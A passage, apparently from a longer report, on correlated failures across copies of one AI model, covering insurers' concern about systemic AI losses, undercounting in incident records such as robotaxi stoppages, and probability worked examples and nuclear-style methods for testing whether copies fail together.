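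Insurers raise the same concern. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent. He said it could not absorb a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

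Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, worry about the same accumulation. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, has warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries, and that the total is hard to estimate with existing methods. A traditional catastrophe such as a flood usually has geographical limits, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering companies in different regions. Covering different regions does little to spread the risk of a model failure if the companies all use the same model.

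Insurers can respond by restricting cover. The insurer AIG proposed exclusions for AI, though it told regulators it had no plans to apply them immediately. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are moving away from "silent AI" cover, in which an ordinary policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. Excluding AI removes the insurer's exposure to a shared failure but leaves clients without cover for isolated mistakes, which insurers could pool in the usual way.

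CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It bases the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law governing compensation for nuclear accidents. These proposals and exclusions show that insurers and policy researchers take shared failure seriously, but they don't measure how often it happens. Insurers also have a commercial interest in limiting what they cover.

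### What incident reports leave out

Incident records can't fill this gap, because they mostly count events rather than the copies affected. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage as a single incident, although it affected at least 100 cars. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) also treats it as one event. A single robotaxi that stopped for five minutes on an ordinary day probably wouldn't appear in either record.

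Suppose a fleet has 10,000 isolated failures and one event in which 100 copies fail together, so about 1% of all failures are shared. If a database records the event but only one in 1,000 of the isolated failures, it will have eleven entries, ten isolated and one shared. Counting entries would suggest that 9% of failures are shared, while counting copies would suggest 91%. Neither count can be corrected without knowing how many isolated failures went unreported.

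Companies may withhold the missing numbers. At a regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo would not publicly disclose how many stops its cars had made during the power cut, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released the total three weeks later but continued to claim confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, which could show how often cars stop on ordinary days. City records are also incomplete. SFMTA believes it heavily undercounted the cars' interference with public transport during the power cut, because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

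Shared failures can also go unreported. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when several AI agents built on one model make the same mistake, people may take their agreement as confirmation. Unlike a hundred stopped cars, three copies approving the same faulty spreadsheet may give no sign that anything went wrong.

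## What each view predicts for a fleet, and which data would decide

An operator who can't see such shared mistakes has to calculate how often they happen, and the answer depends on which of the four positions they accept. The table applies each position to the three checkers from the opening example and adds the extreme case of copies that always miss the same mistakes. In every row, the copies miss 1% of mistakes on average.

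| What the operator assumes | All three miss a mistake | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, known p of 1% | 0.000001 | 0.0297 |
| Independent misses, known rates of 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.00000003 | 0.0299 |
| One shared p, unknown, with a mean of 1% | 0.0000058 | 0.0294 |
| A common cause behind 10% of each copy's misses | 0.0010 | 0.0277 |
| Copies always miss the same mistakes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

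If three copies are each known to fail with probability p = 0.01, the product rule gives a probability of 0.01³ that all three fail and 1 − 0.99³ that at least one fails. The objection that copies are not interchangeable gives them different known rates. With rates of 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001, the same two probabilities are 0.028 × 0.001 × 0.001 and 1 − 0.972 × 0.999².

For the unknown p, the mixing distribution is Beta(1, 99), which has density 99(1 − p)⁹⁸ and no connection with the beta factor. An assessor who gives equal weight to every value of p and then sees 98 test runs without a failure will hold exactly this distribution. Its mean is 1%, and its standard deviation is almost as large. The two probabilities are

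E[p³] = (1 × 2 × 3) / (100 × 101 × 102) = 0.0000058

1 − E[(1 − p)³] = 1 − (99 × 100 × 101) / (100 × 101 × 102) = 0.0294

In the common-cause row, a cause that defeats every copy occurs with probability 0.001, and each copy otherwise misses the mistake by itself with probability 0.009. That gives

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0010

1 − 0.999 × 0.991³ = 0.0277

If copies always fail together instead of following the product rule, the probability that all of them fail is 10,000 times higher, while the probability that at least one fails is only two-thirds lower. The dispute therefore matters most to operators who use extra copies as a safeguard. The 10% is only an illustration. The earlier model that misses half of the subtle mistakes would give a 0.0025 probability that all copies fail and a 0.0175 probability that at least one does.

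### Which way the product rule errs

The expected number of misses per mistake is 0.03 in every row, because expected values add whether or not the outcomes are independent. It also equals the any-fail probability multiplied by the average number of copies that miss when at least one does. That average is 1.01 under the product rule, 1.08 with the common cause and 3 if the copies always fail together. Because the expected number stays the same, misses that cluster together fall on fewer mistakes. Under positive dependence, the product rule therefore underestimates the all-fail probability and overestimates the any-fail probability.

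For more than two copies, "positive dependence" must mean more than a positive correlation between each pair, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the copies fail together. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* gives a sufficient condition. The copies' outcomes are *associated* if Cov(f, g) ≥ 0 for any two functions f and g of those outcomes that never decrease when one more copy fails.

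The direction of the error follows in two steps. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing f = X₁X₂ and g = X₃ gives

E[X₁X₂X₃] ≥ E[X₁X₂] E[X₃] ≥ E[X₁] E[X₂] E[X₃]

where the last step uses f = X₁ and g = X₂. So the all-fail probability is at least the product. Choosing f = −(1 − X₁)(1 − X₂) and g = −(1 − X₃) shows in the same way that the chance of no failure is at least the product of the separate chances, so the any-fail probability is at most what the product rule gives.

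The idea came from reliability work at Boeing, which *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) had described a year earlier. *Relationships Among Some Concepts of Bivariate Dependence* (Esary and Proschan, 1972) gives a condition for two lifetimes that is easier to judge. The lifetimes are associated if, the longer we know one copy to have lasted, the more likely the other is to last beyond any given time.

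If copies share an unknown failure probability p and fail independently given p, their failures are positively associated, because a higher p makes every copy more likely to fail. By de Finetti's theorem, this holds for every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. It may not hold for small fleets, where one copy's failure can make another's less likely, just as dealing an ace from a pack makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Joag-Dev and Proschan call this pattern negative association in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*.

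The copies with rates of 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% are an example of this if the operator knows the three rates but not which copy has which. The outcomes are then exchangeable. If one copy misses a mistake, it is probably the weak one, so the other two are probably strong. Two copies picked at random both miss with probability 0.000019, compared with 0.0001 under the product rule at the average rate. Known differences between copies therefore reverse the direction of the product rule's error, so it overestimates the probability that all copies fail.

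### A thousand copies

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies on separate tasks, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. As with the insurer's 1,000 companies, the expected number of failures is ten whether or not the copies fail independently. Dependence changes only the spread around ten.

| What the operator assumes | Standard deviation | At least 1 fails | At least 30 fail | At least 100 fail |
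|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, known p | 3.1 | 99.996% | one in 5 million | practically 0 |
| One shared p, unknown | 10.4 | 91% | 5.7% | one in 20,000 |
| Common cause behind 10% of failures | 31.5 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All fail together | 99.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The standard deviations come from the earlier variance formula, nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ), with σ² equal to 0.01 × 0.99. Under the Beta(1, 99) distribution, the correlation ρ between two copies is 1/101, so the variance rises from 9.9 to

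9.9 × (1 + 999/101) = 107.8

and its square root is 10.4. A correlation of about 1% is enough to more than triple the standard deviation, because a thousand copies form almost half a million pairs.

The operator needs to know how many copies might fail at once, and the product rule greatly understates the risk of many failures. If the staff can deal with up to 29 failures a month, the rule gives a one in 5 million chance that they will be overwhelmed. With an unknown p, the chance is more than one in 20. The rule seems safe if the operator looks only at the any-fail probability, since it gives 99.996% where the true figure might be 91%, but a failure somewhere in the fleet is close to certain in both cases.

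Uncertainty about p and a common cause also call for different precautions. If p is 3%, the operator will probably see this in the first month and can expect similar months until someone improves the model. The common cause occurs once in a thousand months on average. In the other months about nine copies fail, which looks normal, so the operator gets almost no warning from past failures. To prepare for the common cause, the operator has to hold spare capacity or limit how many copies it can affect.

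### Whether data remove the dependence

Defenders of the product rule say that testing settles the matter. For the shared unknown p, they are largely right. After 100 failures in 10,000 test runs, Beta(1, 99) becomes Beta(101, 9,999), whose mean is still 1%. The chance that all three checkers miss a mistake is then

(101 × 102 × 103) / (10,100 × 10,101 × 10,102) = 0.00000103

This is 3% above the product rule's figure, but before the tests it was almost six times as high. The common-cause figure stays near 0.001, because tests of one copy at a time don't show which failures would have affected the others too.

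The number of failures matters more than the number of runs. After F failures, the variance of p is roughly m²/F, and each pair among n copies adds about 1/F to the relative error. The product rule therefore underestimates the all-fail probability by a proportion of about

n(n − 1) / (2F)

as long as the result is small. For three copies, ten failures leave an error of about 30%, and a thousand leave 0.3%.

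When testing finds no failures, the formula no longer holds, and more testing does not shrink the proportional error. Suppose an assessor starts with equal weight on every p and then sees a million runs without a failure. The mean of p falls to about one in a million, but E[p³], the probability that three copies all fail, is six times the cube of the mean. For ten copies, the ratio is 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million. Developers test hardest for grave failures they hope never to see, and for those failures the two-stage argument applies just as strongly however many clean tests they run. The probabilities themselves become very small, though, so the ratio matters only to someone who relies on a very small figure.

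The runs must also be informative about future work. Ten thousand runs on the same ten spreadsheets provide little information about p, because they mostly measure performance on those spreadsheets. Runs of last month's version are evidence about the current p only to the extent that any update since then has left p unchanged.

### Two corrections in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers correct separately for the state-of-knowledge correlation and for common-cause failures. In its guide NUREG-1855 (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises including both, because correcting for one does not account for the other.

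The guide illustrates the state-of-knowledge correlation with two valves in parallel, using figures from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. Each valve fails to open with a mean probability of 0.0015. Squaring this gives 0.00000225 for the probability that both fail, but the mean of the squared probability is 0.000006, which is 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also makes the variance about 50 times too small, so the result looks much more certain than it is.

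To include the correlation, analysts simulate the plant many times. In each run they draw one failure rate and use it for every valve in the group, just as Singpurwalla and colleagues generate two lifetimes from a shared propensity. Components that share a failure rate need not share a common cause. According to the NRC, a common-cause group may consist of the pumps in one system, while the state-of-knowledge group includes every pump of that type in the plant. For AI copies, the three checkers that read one spreadsheet would form a common-cause group, while the state-of-knowledge group would include every copy whose failure rate the operator took from the same tests.

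Ignoring the correlation can also remove a risk from the analysis. Analysts simplify a plant model by dropping combinations of failures whose probability is below some cut-off, and the product rule can give a probability below the cut-off when the true one is above it. With a cut-off of two in a million, an operator using the product rule would drop the failure of all three checkers, but one who allowed for an unknown p would keep it.

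In a whole plant, the state-of-knowledge correlation usually matters less than common causes. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) found that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several plant models, and that common-cause terms tended to add more. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, says the correlation matters less because many different kinds of failure contribute to core damage, and because data from the plant itself reduce the number of components whose failure rates are estimated from shared data.

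A fleet of copies lacks the first of these protections. EPRI calculates that if the 95th percentile of the failure rate of three similar components is three times the median, the correlation changes the total risk by 10% once about 3% of that risk comes from all three failing together. When the risk in question is that three copies of one model all fail, that share is 100%.

The nuclear practice supports both the two-stage argument and the common-cause objection, since each describes a dependence that the other leaves out. Engineers need records of joint failures to measure how strong the common causes are.

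### The same runs in a different arrangement

An operator can get such records without running more tests. Rather than use the 10,000 test runs to give 10,000 different inputs to one copy each, the operator could give 3,333 inputs to three copies each, which takes 9,999 runs. The table gives the expected number of inputs on which one, two or three copies fail.

| What is true of the copies | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
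|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p of 1% | 98.0 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| Independent, rates of 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Common cause behind 10% of failures | 88.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Half of the subtle mistakes missed, nothing else | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| All fail together | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

Each row adds up to about 100 failures, so an operator who records only the total, 100 failures in 9,999 runs, cannot tell the rows apart, even though their failure patterns are very different. Even one input on which all three copies failed would be strong evidence for the common cause. The probability of seeing at least one such input is 96% with the common cause and 0.3% with independent copies.

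A test on a few thousand inputs can refute the product rule but is too small to confirm it. If the three copies never all failed together on 3,333 inputs, the operator could be 95% confident only that the all-fail probability was below about 3/3,333, or 0.0009, which is 900 times the product rule's figure of one in a million. A common cause behind 1% of failures would have a 72% chance of producing no joint failure in that test, yet it would make the all-fail probability about a hundred times the product rule's figure. To support one in a million directly, the operator would need about three million inputs without a joint failure.

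Extra inputs help more than extra copies in finding causes that defeat every copy, because a thousand copies that fail on one input still reveal only one such cause. Extra copies do help to measure causes that defeat some copies and spare others. If K of n copies fail on an input, then

K(K − 1)(K − 2) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2))

is the chance that three copies picked from the n all failed. For 10 failures among 20 copies, it is 0.105. Averaged over the inputs, this estimates the all-fail probability for three copies without assuming any model of the dependence.

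Using failure records from small groups to predict how large ones fail is riskier than the reverse. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how nuclear analysts adjust records from groups of one size to fit groups of another. It also mentions early doubts about the method, especially when the group under study is larger than the one in the records. An operator who wants to know how twenty copies fail together should therefore test twenty copies rather than extrapolate from a smaller group.

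### What to record

The copies should also run at the same time. Some shared causes lie in the input and others in the moment, such as a faulty server or a bad update, and a complete test has to separate them. One way is to compare three arrangements:

- the same input to several copies at the same time
- the same input to several copies on different days
- separate inputs to several copies at the same time

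If copies fail together in the first two arrangements but not in the third, the input is probably the cause. If they fail together in the first and third but not in the second, the cause is probably the servers, the network or the version in use at that moment. Of the three arrangements, ordinary traffic provides only an approximation of the third.

Counting failures that happen "at the same time" requires choosing an interval. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that engineers have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. A nuclear-industry definition requires the faults to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while a NASA definition counts failures over a whole mission. For AI copies, a sensible interval is the time the operator needs to detect a fault and stop the other copies. If that takes a day, an attack that reaches ten copies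 over six hours counts as one joint failure.

Operators should record the input, copy, deployment, model version, server, time and outcome of every run, including successful runs. The US database of common-cause failures in nuclear plants offers a partial model. As Ma, Atwood and Schroeder describe, it stores coded common-cause events together with the number of independent failures. Analysts assess how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures were and how likely a shared cause was. They classify causes as component, design, environment, human or other. The number of independent failures is needed to calculate what share of all failures was joint, and present records of AI incidents lack it.

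### Which result would favour which position

The product rule would gain support if joint failures on the same inputs were about as rare as the product of the measured failure rates, and if failures on separate inputs did not cluster in time. Existing results already count heavily against the rule for copies given the same input. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, where independence would give zero. The question is still open for separate inputs because nobody seems to have published joint failure records from a large fleet.

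Testing the two-stage argument requires comparing versions of a model, because each version has a single p on a given kind of work. Within one version, copies that share an unknown p produce the same pattern as independent copies, so the table of 3,333 inputs has no separate row for them. If failure rates differ between versions by more than chance allows, a few early runs of one copy of a new version will help to predict how all the other copies of that version behave.

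An analyst who does not separate the versions could mistake this for a common cause. Suppose half the runs come from a version that fails 0.5% of the time and half from one that fails 1.5% of the time. Three copies of the same version then all fail with probability

½ × 0.005³ + ½ × 0.015³ = 0.00000175

which is 75% more than the product rule gives at the average rate of 1%. Yet within each version the product rule is exactly right.

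The common-cause objection predicts that joint failures will remain after the analyst separates the versions and measures each one's failure rate. Their share of all failures should settle at a positive value as the number of inputs grows. If it falls towards the level that independence implies, the objection is much weaker for the kind of input tested.

Those who deny that copies are interchangeable would compare the number of failures in each copy. At failure rates of 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, one copy would have about 93 of the 100 failures and the others about three each, whereas interchangeable copies would have about 33 each. Separating the data by deployment can also show whether joint failures occur only among copies with similar instructions or tools. If so, the operator could reduce them by mixing deployments. If joint failures are just as common between very different deployments, the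 cause probably lies in the weights or something else all the copies share, and mixing deployments will not help.

More than one of these results could appear in the same data. Versions may differ, some deployments may be weaker than others, and hard inputs may make every copy fail. The operator would then have to apply each correction in proportion to its measured size, as nuclear analysts do.

Tests on random inputs don't show what happens when an attacker searches for the worst input, so the operator also needs trials in which people attack one copy and then try the successful attacks on the other copies. Updates and power cuts are too rare for a planned test. The only evidence about them is the working fleet's record of how many copies were exposed to each event and how many failed. This evidence accumulates slowly. A developer who releases ten updates a year gets ten observations a year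 of what an update can do to the whole fleet, even if the copies handle a billion tasks in that time.
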